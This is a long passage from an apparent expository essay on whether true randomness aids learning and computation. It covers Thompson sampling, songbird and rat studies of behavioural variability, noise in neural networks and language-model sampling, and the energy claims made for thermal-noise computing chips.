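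Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, tested unmodified Thompson sampling in simulations adapted from papers that had proposed special methods for delayed results, and it matched or beat those methods. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that Thompson sampling's long-run performance is the same when results arrive in batches, provided the batches do not grow exponentially. The number of batches then only has to grow slightly faster than ln T, where T is the total number of choices.

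*Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) reports that batched Thompson sampling beat an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule in every experiment, even though the ordinary rule saw each result immediately. This comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness, because an upper-confidence-bound rule whose exploration bonus is too large can lose to Thompson sampling even when both see every result immediately.

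Randomness is a simple way to deal with delays, but a deterministic rule can also spread its choices if it counts each play before the result arrives. UCB1's bonus for B would then shrink with every visitor, and after about 50 visitors the rule would go back to A. Thomas Desautels and colleagues published a method based on this idea in 2014.

Identical learners that share their results have a similar problem, because under a deterministic rule they all make the same choice. Maria Dimakopoulou and Benjamin Van Roy (2018) showed that drawing fresh samples at every moment is not ideal either, since a learner that keeps switching plans may never complete a long one. In their solution, each learner receives its own random seed at the start and then acts deterministically on that seed and the shared results. The learners only need to differ from one another, like the computers in the ring that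 had to choose a leader.

Randomness matters most when an opponent sets the payouts. If a gambler chooses between two machines by a deterministic rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make the chosen machine pay nothing and the other pay out on every play. After a million plays the gambler has won nothing, though always playing one of the machines would have paid at least 500,000 times. Exp3, a randomized rule developed by Peter Auer and colleagues, chooses each machine with a probability that depends on its past payouts, and keeps the expected regret below about 3,100 in the same situation. The advantage is algorithmic, like that of mixed strategies in matching pennies.

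### A brain area that varies birdsong

Animals also face bandit problems, and in songbirds researchers have found a brain area that produces variation for learning. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and then practises for weeks, singing highly variable versions that gradually approach the model. One pathway in its brain produces the song. A second pathway, which passes through the basal ganglia, feeds into the first through the variation-producing area, called LMAN.

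Kao, Doupe and Brainard (2005), in *Contributions of an avian basal ganglia-forebrain circuit to real-time modulation of song*, studied adult finches, which can sing their learned song without this second pathway. Electrically stimulating LMAN while a bird sang briefly changed its song. They also linked the more variable LMAN activity seen when a male sings alone to more variable song.

In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) temporarily silenced LMAN with a drug in seven young finches. When the birds sang again, within about an hour and a half, their songs were much more uniform. In six birds, the average score for how much a syllable varied between renditions, measured across 25 syllables, fell from 0.46 to 0.26. This removed 75 per cent of the difference between young birds and adults singing to a female, which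 is the most uniform kind of song. The variability returned by the next day, and injecting the drug into a neighbouring area had no significant effect.

The activity of LMAN neurons during singing was almost unrelated from one rendition to the next, with an average correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.90 for adult neurons in the song pathway. But in 13 of 17 LMAN neurons that project to the song pathway, the firing followed the song slightly more closely than expected by chance. Ölveczky and colleagues suggested that LMAN might steer the variation towards better songs as well as produce it. Aaron Andalman and Fee later found evidence for this. After birds had learned to shift the pitch of a syllable, silencing LMAN immediately removed part of the shift.

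Birds can learn from surprisingly small variations in their song. Tumer and Brainard (2007), in *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, used a computer to monitor the pitch of one syllable in the stable songs of adult Bengalese finches and play a burst of noise when the pitch was on one side of a boundary. The birds quickly shifted that syllable away from the noise without changing the rest of the song. Moving the boundary in small steps drove the pitch completely outside its original range, and the pitch went back when the noise stopped (UCSF, *Songbirds offer clues to highly practiced motor skills in humans*, 2007).

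An invented example shows why the variation is necessary. Suppose a bird sings a syllable at 3,000 hertz on average, with a standard deviation of 30 hertz, and hears noise whenever the pitch is above 3,000. The renditions without noise average about 2,976 hertz, so a bird that aims for their average lowers its pitch by about 24 hertz, which reduces the noise. A bird that always sang the same pitch could not find out which direction was better.

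The variation does not have to be truly random. Darshan, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *A canonical neural mechanism for behavioral variability*, modelled LMAN and its target as networks with strong excitation and inhibition, which produce irregular firing by themselves. In a single such network, the irregularities of many neurons average out before they reach the muscles. The model avoids this because target neurons that control the same muscles share some of their input from LMAN, so they vary together. Recordings from singing finches fitted the model, showing near-zero correlations among LMAN neurons and substantial correlations among neurons in the target area.

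The model also reproduced the irregular timing of early babbling in three species of songbird and in human infants aged five to six months. A deterministic network might therefore provide enough variation for learning to sing or speak, but the match does not show that the networks in birds and babies are deterministic.

### Rats that stop responding to rewards

Random choice is a disadvantage if it leads an animal to ignore what it could learn. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer program predicted each choice from the earlier ones. A rat got a reward only when the prediction was wrong, so a rat choosing completely at random would earn a reward half the time.

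Against a weak program, which acted only on strong habits, rats earned rewards on 41.6 per cent of trials on average. Some reached 60 per cent, better than random play, so they had learned to exploit the program. The strongest program combined many faint patterns into one prediction. The team ran it on the choices rats had made against the weak program and found that it would have cut their rewards to 30.6 per cent. But rats that actually faced it earned about as much as the others in their first session, because their choices became harder to predict.

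The team then secretly changed the task so that choosing left, left, right (or, for some rats, right, right, left) always earned a reward. Repeating this pattern would earn a reward on a third of trials, and choosing at random on about 16 per cent. Eight rats that had faced a program of medium strength reached about 24 per cent by the third session, the same as rats with long training. Sixteen rats that had faced the strongest program reached only 14.5 per cent. In the first session they had produced the pattern by chance nearly as often as the other eight, but they did not learn from the rewards.

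Tervo and colleagues tried to imitate these rats with a deterministic learning algorithm that tracks the value of each choice after each recent history. No version matched both how well the rats did against the strongest program and how badly they did on the hidden pattern, unless the researchers cut off its feedback. In the rats, the switch depended on input from the locus coeruleus, which releases noradrenaline, to the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area involved in modelling the task. Increasing this input stopped the rats from using a model, and suppressing it restored their sensitivity to rewards.

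This is good evidence that brains can deliberately make unpredictable choices. It does not show where the unpredictability comes from, since chaos would have defeated the program just as thermal noise would.

People may switch to random choice too readily. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that players of a competitive game became more random after losing a round, and that players who did this more were less successful against both simulated and human opponents. The paper suggests that random choice is a safe default that at least protects people from opponents who can predict them.

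### Imprecise learning in people

When people choose an option that has paid less so far, they may be exploring, or they may have misjudged its value. In the Horizon task, a bandit task, Robert Wilson and colleagues found that people explored more when they had more choices left in which to use what they learned. Some of this exploration was directed toward the option they knew less about, and some was random. *Understanding psychiatric disorder by capturing ecologically relevant features of learning and decision-making* notes that magnetic stimulation of a frontal brain area changed directed but not random exploration, which suggests that the two depend on different processes.

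Findling and colleagues (2019) looked for a third source of variation, imprecision in the learning itself. In their model, people update the value of an option after each reward, but each update contains an error whose typical size is a fixed fraction of the update. The median fraction for the 29 people they tested was about 0.25. At that fraction, an update of 20 points is typically off by 5 and an update of 4 points by 1. This noise explained most choices of lower-valued options, which other models would have counted as exploration.

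Learning noise of this kind could still be useful, because a surprising result causes a large update, and therefore a large error, just when the situation may have changed. However, *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* found that people in a more changeable task chose more variably but learned more precisely. If learning noise existed to help people cope with change, one would expect more of it in the more changeable task.

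Some of the apparent noise isn't random. Findling and Wyart estimate that about 30 per cent of it comes from consistent biases, and the review *Noise in Cognition* notes that deterministic calculations could explain some results that researchers attribute to computational noise. Beck and colleagues argued that wrong assumptions could likewise explain some of the apparent noise in perception.

### Artificial networks trained with noise

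*Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making* (Findling and Wyart, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that noise could contribute to general intelligence. Findling and Wyart trained recurrent neural networks, in which each step depends on the network's previous activity, on a simple task and then tested them on a harder version without further training. They added random noise to the activity of every unit at every step in some networks and kept the calculations exact in the others.

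In one experiment, the networks learned which of two actions each of eight symbols favoured. The test then showed several different symbols in a row, and the best choice depended on combining them. Both kinds of network had learned the individual symbols equally well, but the exact networks used only the first symbol, while the noisy ones used all of them and gave more weight to the more reliable symbols. The noisy networks chose correctly 87.3 per cent of the time, close to the 91.9 per cent of an ideal observer. Networks trained with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, chose correctly 84.7 per cent of the time.

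In another experiment, the networks learned to find the better of two options, which paid out 95 and 5 per cent of the time. In the test, the options swapped halfway through. Exact networks usually stayed with their original choice, while networks with moderate noise switched quickly.

Findling and Wyart also switched the noise off after training, and performance on the harder tasks fell. This may mean that the noise was useful, or only that the networks had adapted to it during training. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, trained networks to calculate simple functions and move through a maze, and found that networks with noise inside their units often worked best at the noise level used in training. Without noise, their outputs were consistently wrong in one direction.

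The units Eckstein and Srinivasan used output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs on unchanged. An input of 0 gives an output of 0, but if noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the input vary around 0, the output averages 0.4 because the unit cuts off the negative half. Training adjusts the rest of the network to that average, so removing the noise makes every later calculation slightly wrong. Adding a constant 0.4 to the output would correct this error without randomness. When Eckstein and Srinivasan added the noise after the cut-off instead, the networks worked best without noise.

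Eckstein and Srinivasan's explanation does not fully account for Findling and Wyart's results, because the noisy networks also generalized better than networks trained without noise. But noise-free networks trained directly on changeable rewards did almost as well as noisy ones, and when training and test used the same task, removing the noise improved performance. Findling and Wyart also cite work in which noise-free networks with gates, which control how much of its past activity each unit keeps, learned at one level of change and adapted to others. So noise can substitute for training on a wider range of tasks, which may matter a great deal to an animal that cannot rehearse every situation, but other designs can provide some of the same benefit.

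The human evidence is weaker. Among 198 people who played an online task with drifting rewards, those with moderate learning noise earned more than those with the least. But the study only observed each person's noise level, so another trait of the least noisy players, such as rigidly sticking to one option, might explain the difference.

### Noise from small training batches

Most artificial neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, a program calculates how small changes to the network's connections would affect its errors, then adjusts the connections to reduce those errors. Full-batch training uses every example at each step. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch, so each step goes in a slightly wrong direction.

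Researchers long thought this noise helped networks generalize, or do well on new examples. Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that small batches led networks to flat regions, where small changes to the connections hardly affect the errors, and that large batches led to sharp regions and worse results on new examples. The noise seemed to move networks away from solutions that fitted only the training data.

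Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 50,000 of them for training. To replace the noise, they limited the size of large steps and added a penalty that imitates a known side effect of small batches. The table shows accuracy on new photographs. The larger training set includes fixed, altered copies of each photograph.

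| Training method | Steps | 50,000 photographs | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches, standard settings | 117,000 | 84.3% | 95.2% |
| Small batches, tuned settings | 117,000 | 90.1% | not given |
| Full batch with limit and penalty | 3,000 | 89.2% | 95.1% |

The full-batch method was nearly as accurate, and Geiping and colleagues concluded that generalization does not require noise. But the method needed far more computation. With 128 photographs in each small batch, 117,000 steps process about 15 million photographs. Three thousand full-batch steps process 150 million, or 1.5 billion with the larger set, and the penalty adds more work.

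Small batches save work by estimating an average, as in the opinion poll. A full batch of 50,000 photographs takes about 390 times as much work as a batch of 128, but reduces the typical error of each step only about twentyfold, so many rough steps are usually better than a few precise ones.

Later work mostly supports this explanation. Nikhil Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained image and language networks that saw each example only once, which is close to how developers train large language models. Small batches did not improve generalization, and their only benefit was that each step took less computation. Courtney Paquette and colleagues (2022) proved for a simpler kind of model that the noise itself makes generalization worse, although small batches can still speed up training.

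The batches don't have to be random either. Yucheng Lu, Wentao Guo and Christopher De Sa (2022) developed GraB, which uses the idea behind herding to order the examples so that the errors of successive steps cancel. In their experiments, it trained networks faster than random shuffling. Random shuffling remains popular because it is simple and needs almost no extra memory or computation.

### Many answers from one language model

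A language model calculates a probability for every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. A program then picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Randomness makes little difference to the accuracy of a single answer. Matthew Renze and Erhan Guven (2024) varied the temperature between 0 and 1 on multiple-choice problems and found no significant effect on accuracy.

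Randomness becomes useful when a program collects several answers and picks the most common one. Suppose a model gets a question right 40 per cent of the time and makes its most common mistake 15 per cent of the time. About 16 of 40 answers will be right and about six will share that mistake, so the program will almost certainly pick the right answer. But if one mistake appears 50 per cent of the time, the program will usually pick that instead.

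Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2022) called this method self-consistency. With Google's model PaLM, it raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5 per cent, for a single answer made by choosing the most probable token at each step, to 74.4 per cent, for a vote among 40 samples. Voting helped less when the answers came from beam search, a deterministic method that keeps the most probable sequences it finds, because those answers were too similar. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a vote among 64 answers raised the score of its reasoning model R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 71.0 to 86.7 per cent.

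Even rare successes are valuable if a program can check answers. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on real software faults. An open model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each. The 56 per cent figure assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt.

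None of these comparisons is fair to the single answer, because 40 answers take about 40 times as much computation as one. A fairer test gives one answer the same number of tokens, so that the model can reason for longer or revise its work. Three studies from 2025 reached different conclusions:

- *The Sequential Edge*, by Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra, compared the two approaches at equal numbers of tokens with five open models on three sets of hard problems. Revising earlier attempts beat voting among independent ones in 95.6 per cent of the configurations they tested.
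- *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, by Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues, found that longer reasoning often made answers worse, because the models replaced right answers with wrong ones when they revised. Independent attempts worked better.
- *Let Me Think!*, by Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues, showed that on some problems, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected, one long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short ones.

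These results depend on the kind of problem and on how well a model corrects itself. Finding a connection through 50 links takes 50 steps in order, and no number of short attempts can replace them. Independent attempts help more when a problem has many possible approaches and a model tends to persist with a bad one. None of the three studies isolates the effect of randomness, because the long answers usually involve random draws too. But they show that much of the gain from sampling many answers may come from the extra computation.

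Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee a single answer either. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent the same request to a language model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server processed a varying number of other people's requests at the same time, which changed how it rounded numbers. After the team corrected this, all 1,000 answers were identical. Someone who saw only the answers might have mistaken this variation for chance, and neuroscientists may make the same mistake when they cannot measure all of a neuron's inputs.

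### Exploration during AI training

Reinforcement learning rewards successful behaviour and is now a standard stage in training language models, where it depends on sampled answers. DeepSeek's method draws a group of answers to each question and compares each one with the group's average. If four of 16 answers are right and each earns one point, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the right answers more probable. If all 16 answers were identical, every difference would be zero and the network would learn nothing from them.

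Purely random exploration can also be very wasteful. Ian Osband and colleagues tested learners on a grid 20 steps deep, where each step goes left or right and only going right every time leads to the large reward. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. A deterministic learner that remembers the grid and always heads for an untried move needs at most 420 attempts, because the grid has 210 positions with two moves each.

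Successful systems often combine planned exploration with a little randomness. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches for moves with a deterministic rule similar to an upper confidence bound. During training, it also added random noise at the start of each search and drew some of its moves at random. Without this variation, two copies with the same network would have played the same game again and again.

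The strongest AI systems of 2026 also explore with pseudorandom numbers. Standard software for neural networks, such as PyTorch and JAX, uses seeded generators for random choices, including a network's initial connections, the order of its training examples and the tokens in its answers. A language model needs about one pseudorandom number per token but billions of arithmetic operations to calculate the token's probabilities, so generating the random numbers adds almost nothing to the computation.

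The success of these systems is strong evidence against a source advantage in learning and choice. If high-level exploration depended on true randomness, they should have reached a limit that better networks and more training could not remove, and none has appeared. All of them explore randomly, so their success does not show that random exploration is unnecessary. A brain's variability may be as useful as sampling is to a language model, but a computer can get the same benefit with a few extra operations per choice.

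## The energy cost of making, using and suppressing noise

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The climate physicist Tim Palmer points out in the World Economic Forum's *Noise in the brain helps us think better* (2022) that a large supercomputer uses about a million times as much. He thinks the brain saves energy partly by tolerating noise. Showing that pseudorandom numbers can do the same job as noise would not refute this, because they might use much more energy.

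*AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (Coles, 2026) argues that determinism requires digital chips to spend energy on suppressing physical noise, generating pseudorandom numbers, and keeping all their parts in step. Coles works for a company that sells an alternative, so the amount of energy each of these uses needs checking.

### What reliability costs

A signal made of many small random events becomes more precise only slowly as the number of events grows. In the earlier example, the patch of membrane with a million ion channels was a hundred times as precise as the one with 100, but it had 10,000 times as many channels. The neuron has to pump back every ion that flows through them, so its energy use also rises about 10,000 times. Synapses follow the same rule, so halving the random variation in their total signal takes four times as many packets of transmitter.

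Yes-or-no signals take much less energy to protect from noise. Suppose a wire on a chip carries 0 volts for a 0 and 0.7 volts for a 1, and the circuit at the far end reads anything above 0.35 volts as a 1. On a wire 3 micrometres long, thermal noise is typically about 2 millivolts, so it would have to be about 170 times its usual size to cause an error. The energy of a pulse is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage and the threshold to a tenth would save 99 per cent of the energy. The noise would still have to be 17 times its usual size to cause an error, which has a probability of less than one in 10^60.

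Thermal noise is therefore not the main reason today's chips use so much energy. Engineers keep the voltage up because transistors switch slowly and leak current at low voltages, and because no two transistors are exactly alike. Only a small part of the energy used on a wire like this one is needed to overcome thermal noise, although *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), an article from the British research funder ARIA, describes ordinary chips as fighting "a constant war against the natural, chaotic vibration of atoms".

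### Synapses that save energy by failing

William Levy and Robert Baxter (2002) proposed that saving energy explains why many spikes release no transmitter. A neuron collects signals from thousands of synapses, but in each short interval it either fires or doesn't. If it fires in 5 per cent of intervals, its output carries at most 0.29 bits per interval. Any further information it collects from its inputs is wasted.

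Suppose each synapse fails on a fraction f of spikes, and spikes are rare. The total number of releases varies partly because different numbers of inputs fire and partly because synapses fail, and the failures cause about a fraction f of the variance. By a standard formula for noisy signals, the total then carries ½ log2(1/f) bits about the inputs. Setting this equal to the neuron's output of H bits gives

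f ≈ 4^(−H)

With H at 0.29 bits, the best failure rate is about 67 per cent, which is within the range found in experiments. The number of synapses cancels out, so the result holds for both large and small neurons.

Suppose an axon fires in 1 per cent of intervals and connects to another neuron at five release sites. If all five sites release on every spike, the receiving neuron gets about 1.6 bits per packet of transmitter. If each site releases with probability 0.2, the neuron misses a third of the spikes but gets 61 per cent of the information for a fifth of the transmitter, or 4.9 bits per packet. A single site that never failed would do better still, at 8.1 bits per packet. Random failure therefore saves energy here because the five sites send the same signal, and not because randomness itself makes transmission more efficient.

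*Noisy Synaptic Conductance* concludes that noise can raise the information per release under fairly broad conditions, but raises the total information only under restricted ones. A deterministic synapse could also save energy, for example by releasing a packet a third of the size on every spike. But such small packets would open few channels, so some thermal noise would return.

Models of whole networks also support the energy argument. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, unreliable synapses reduced the energy needed by networks that learned a task, and most of the energy went to a small set of important connections. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* trained networks to classify inputs while penalizing reliability. Noise then varied across synapses with the activity of their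 inputs, as it does in real data. But these models have to assume how much energy reliability takes, and *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* notes that earlier studies left out the way synapses strengthen or weaken over a burst of spikes.

The best experimental evidence concerns the size of neurons' responses, not their randomness. Julia Harris and colleagues (2015) artificially changed the currents that signals from the eye produce in neurons of the thalamus. Larger currents than normal carried more information, but currents of the natural size carried the most information per unit of energy. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* models this trade-off mathematically.

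Harris, Renaud Jolivet and David Attwell (2012) concluded in a review that most of the brain's energy goes on synaptic transmission. Suppose that transmitter releases and their effects use 10 of the brain's 20 watts, and that one spike in five causes a release. If every spike did, this part would rise to 50 watts and the total to 60, so release failures would cut the brain's energy use threefold. That saving would matter a great deal to an animal that has to find its own food, but it would explain very little of a millionfold gap.

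### Noise as a missing ingredient

In *Solving difficult problems creatively*, Palmer and O'Shea (2015) propose that the brain combines low-energy, noisy processing in thin axons with high-energy, reliable processing in thick ones, and that human creativity is a by-product. They argue that if thermal noise is essential, the brain "will not be fully emulated on an energy-constrained deterministic machine".

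Their energy claim is well supported. A spike in an axon 0.1 micrometres wide moves roughly a tenth as many ions as a spike in an axon 1 micrometre wide, and the thinner axon has a hundredth of the cross-section. Thin axons are also noisier, but in the simulations described earlier they still delivered nearly all their spikes, with only small shifts in timing. These axons save energy because they are thin, and the noise may be only a tolerable side effect.

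The creativity claim depends on an analogy with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. Palmer and O'Shea suggest that noisy processing in the brain supplies candidate ideas, which reliable processing then checks. For example, a brain trying to find out whether the square root of 2 is a fraction might first pick the geometry of circles at random, get nowhere, and then pick the properties of even numbers, which lead to the proof. Palmer and O'Shea present this claim as speculation and report no experiment. Their evidence is that scientists such as Roger Penrose remember having ideas while crossing a road or boarding a bus, but a break could also help because people recover from tiredness or forget a bad approach.

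They also cite bumblebees, which find short routes between flowers although the general problem is hard. The experiment they refer to used four artificial flowers, which a bee can visit in only 24 orders.

Simulated annealing works with pseudorandom numbers, and so do the climate models that Palmer uses as another example. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the width of the boxes can multiply the computation by up to 16. Adding noise to represent small-scale processes such as clouds can improve accuracy with much less extra computation. This advantage comes from the algorithm, and ordinary supercomputers already have it.

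Palmer and O'Shea also consider whether chaos could replace thermal noise in the brain. They doubt it, because a chaotic network's output may be more random at some times than at others, but they say nobody can yet be sure. De Leeuw and colleagues showed in 1956 that access to coin tosses does not let a machine solve problems that no deterministic machine could solve. This counts against a further argument, that quantum noise frees the brain from the limits Kurt Gödel proved for algorithms. AI systems running on digital chips with pseudorandom numbers have also found several of the 2026 proofs described earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that creative mathematics requires thermal noise.

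*Noise Robustness and Conscious Supremacy* (Mogi, 2026) treats the brain's noise as an obstacle. Mogi proposes that consciousness evolved as a way of computing reliably despite this noise, and that it allows some computations that ordinary computers could do in principle but not in a practical time. His candidates include flexible attention, coping with new situations, and making decisions, but he does not measure how long a computer would need for any of them. If he is right, the valuable thing is the brain's method of coping with noise, which a machine without noise would not need. Mogi suggests that noisy conditions could be simulated on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI.

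### How a thermal-noise chip draws a sample

Engineers have started to build chips that use noise in the way Palmer recommends for supercomputers. The US company Extropic starts with a noisy bit, a circuit of about ten ordinary transistors. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) describes running the transistors at such a low voltage that the random movement of electrons makes the output jump between high and low. An input voltage controls how often the output is high. On a test chip, the circuit produced about 10 million random bits a second and used about 0.35 femtojoules for each. A femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule. This is still about 120,000 times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit at room temperature.

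To draw related samples, the chip connects the bits so that each one's input voltage depends on its neighbours. Suppose two bits favour agreement, so that each is high 88 per cent of the time when the other is high and 12 per cent when the other is low. The chip holds the second bit fixed while the first fluctuates, then holds the first while the second fluctuates. Over many rounds, both are high 44 per cent of the time, both are low 44 per cent, and they disagree 12 per cent. This is Gibbs sampling, the chain method from the lawn example, with a physical circuit replacing the random number and the comparison.

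A larger network is laid out like a chessboard. All the black squares change at once while the white squares stay fixed, then the reverse. A grid of resistors adds up the neighbours' influence on each square. After enough rounds, the chip can read out the pattern as a sample.

A single network works poorly on realistic data. If it has learned pictures of both aeroplanes and dogs, images between the two have almost no probability, so the chain stays with one kind for a very long time, as the lawn chain did when both causes were rare. Jelinčič and colleagues therefore use a series of up to eight networks. The first starts from random dots, and each one removes some of the disorder, so no network has to make a large jump.

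Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that each square uses about 2 femtojoules per update. With eight networks of 4,900 squares and 250 rounds each, a picture takes about ten million updates, or 20 billionths of a joule. The noisy bit uses less than a fifth of this. Most of the rest is used to calculate the bias, send signals to neighbours and distribute the clock signal. They kept a shared clock because they found it more efficient in practice than letting every part run at its own pace, which counts against Coles's third cost.

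### Measured and simulated savings

The best-known result from this work is that such a chip would use about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU to make small black-and-white pictures of clothes. The chip has not been built. Jelinčič and colleagues simulated the networks on a GPU, measured only the noisy bit, and used a physical model for everything else. They estimated the GPU's energy use by dividing the number of operations by the manufacturer's rated efficiency, which gives too low a figure. But they compared their design with a general-purpose GPU, not with a digital chip designed for the same networks.

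Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) estimates that a small language model would use 14 times less energy per token on a system pairing a noisy chip with an ordinary programmable one than on an Nvidia H100 GPU running at peak speed, and 139 times less than on an H100 running at 10 per cent of peak speed. The noisy chip would use only 3 per cent of the system's energy, and the ordinary chip would use the rest.

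Two choices in the energy comparison favour the new design. Each unit in the model receives input from only four of 512 possible units, but the GPU estimate is based on processing all 512. The estimates also leave out the last step, which scores every possible next token. Including it would raise the new system's energy use from about 0.3 to 136 microjoules, more than the GPU uses for the other steps even at 10 per cent of its peak. It would also raise the GPU's total.

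In this model, the noise does not help the algorithm. The chip averages 32 samples of each value to get a stable number. The hoped-for energy savings come from low voltages and from storing data next to the circuits that use it. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that the design of the chip, called Z1, was complete and that early access was planned for 2027.

Coles's employer, Normal Computing, has claimed energy savings of up to 1,000 times on selected tasks. ARIA, which funds the company, describes the 1,000-fold saving as a roadmap target and the company's first chip, CN101, as "only an early signal". Coles reports that six CN101 chips together generated small colour pictures close to those produced by ordinary arithmetic, in 62 times fewer cycles than the same chips would need to run the model's hundred layers one after another. This comparison measures time, not energy,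 and doesn't include any other hardware. Normal Computing's *Normal ASICs* lists benchmarking as still to come.

The largest machine of this kind uses no physical noise. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 connected programmable chips that simulate a million noisy bits, called p-bits, and make a trillion updates a second. The machine's task was to find low-energy arrangements of a grid of tiny magnets that pull one another in conflicting directions. Its solutions improved at almost the same rate per round as a GPU's.

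Its random bits came from shift registers, simple pseudorandom generators related to R250, which misled physicists in the 1990s. A smaller version with six chips did slightly worse than the GPU, which Aadit and colleagues attribute to its random numbers and coarser rounding. That version used at most about 70 picojoules per update at its highest speed (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules). They project that a custom chip would need much less power.

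Other groups make noisy bits from tiny magnets that flip by themselves at room temperature. Northwestern University's *A Scalable Probabilistic Computer* (2025) explains that such a magnet needs a few transistors, while a conventional random source can need thousands. Jelinčič and colleagues object that nobody has combined these magnets with ordinary chips on a commercial scale. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* (2026) describes a first step, a magnetic noisy bit built directly on a silicon chip. The team confirmed that the bit's output fluctuates and responds to an input voltage, but did not compare its energy use with other devices'.

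Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has a programme to design computers around such devices. In 2022 its researchers proposed using magnets and tunnel diodes to supply random bits to a brain-like chip, but they did not measure energy use. The same year, Darby Smith and colleagues at Sandia reported that two existing brain-like chips, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, could simulate random walks with less energy than conventional processors. Both chips have built-in pseudorandom generators, so the saving came from their design and not from physical noise.

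| Device | Measured on hardware | Energy claim | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinčič and colleagues' design | 0.35 femtojoules per noisy bit | About 10,000 times less per picture, simulated | GPU at its rated efficiency |
| Extropic's Z1 | No results yet | 14 to 139 times less per token, estimated | H100 GPU running every possible connection |
| Normal Computing's CN101 | 62 times fewer cycles | Up to 1,000 times less, a target | The same chips, one layer at a time (for the cycles) |
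| Aadit and colleagues' machine | A trillion updates a second | Lower power for a custom chip, projected | GPU (for the quality of solutions) |
| Tohoku University's magnetic bit | Controllable fluctuation | None | None |

None of these figures is an independent measurement of the energy that a complete thermal-noise chip uses on an AI task.

### What a pseudorandom number costs

A simple generator called xorshift makes 32 pseudorandom bits by combining a number three times with shifted copies of itself. Mark Horowitz (2014) put the energy of adding two 32-bit numbers at 0.1 picojoules on an older type of chip. Each combining step should use no more than that, so each bit should take at most about 10 femtojoules. A digital circuit might need eight of these bits and a comparison to produce one bit with a chosen bias, which would take roughly 100 femtojoules, compared with 0.35 femtojoules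 for Extropic's noisy bit.

Producing a single biased bit from physical noise therefore takes perhaps 300 times less energy than producing a pseudorandom one, although newer transistors would narrow the gap. In Jelinčič and colleagues' design, switching to pseudorandom bits would raise the energy of an update about fiftyfold, from 2 to about 100 femtojoules. If these rough figures are right, physical noise contributes a factor of about 50 to the claimed 10,000-fold advantage, and the remaining factor of 200 comes from differences in the model and the chip's layout. Testing this would require a digital chip built for the same networks.

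Generating random numbers more efficiently would save today's AI systems very little energy because they use so few of them. Philox, a generator common on GPUs, takes about 25 operations per number. Even Extropic's small language model needs about 23 million operations per token on a GPU, so generating its one random number per token adds only about a millionth to the total. The share is far smaller in large models.

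Coles considers diffusion image generators the clearest case for noisy hardware, because they turn noise into a picture step by step and many versions add fresh noise at each step. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, work on 16,384 numbers and use several hundred billion operations per step. Generating fresh noise for all these numbers takes less than a million operations. Some versions use noise only at the start. Replacing pseudorandom numbers with thermal noise would save almost no energy in either case.

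*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) attributes this balance to the hardware. Designers keep the random steps simple because GPUs run neural networks well, and a machine with very efficient sampling could use random steps that do more of the computation. This is plausible and gives a reason to develop new algorithms, but it does not show that existing ones waste energy on random numbers.

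Generating random numbers takes a much larger share of the energy when a program does very little arithmetic with each one. Updating a noisy bit with 12 neighbours takes about a dozen additions and one random number, so the generator can easily use more energy than the rest of the update. The same would be true of a brain simulation that decided separately whether each synapse releases transmitter. But a program can often avoid this by drawing one random number for many synapses. The total input from 10,000 independent synapses follows a bell curve very closely, so the program can draw that total with one random number instead of 10,000.

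### Training networks with quantum random numbers

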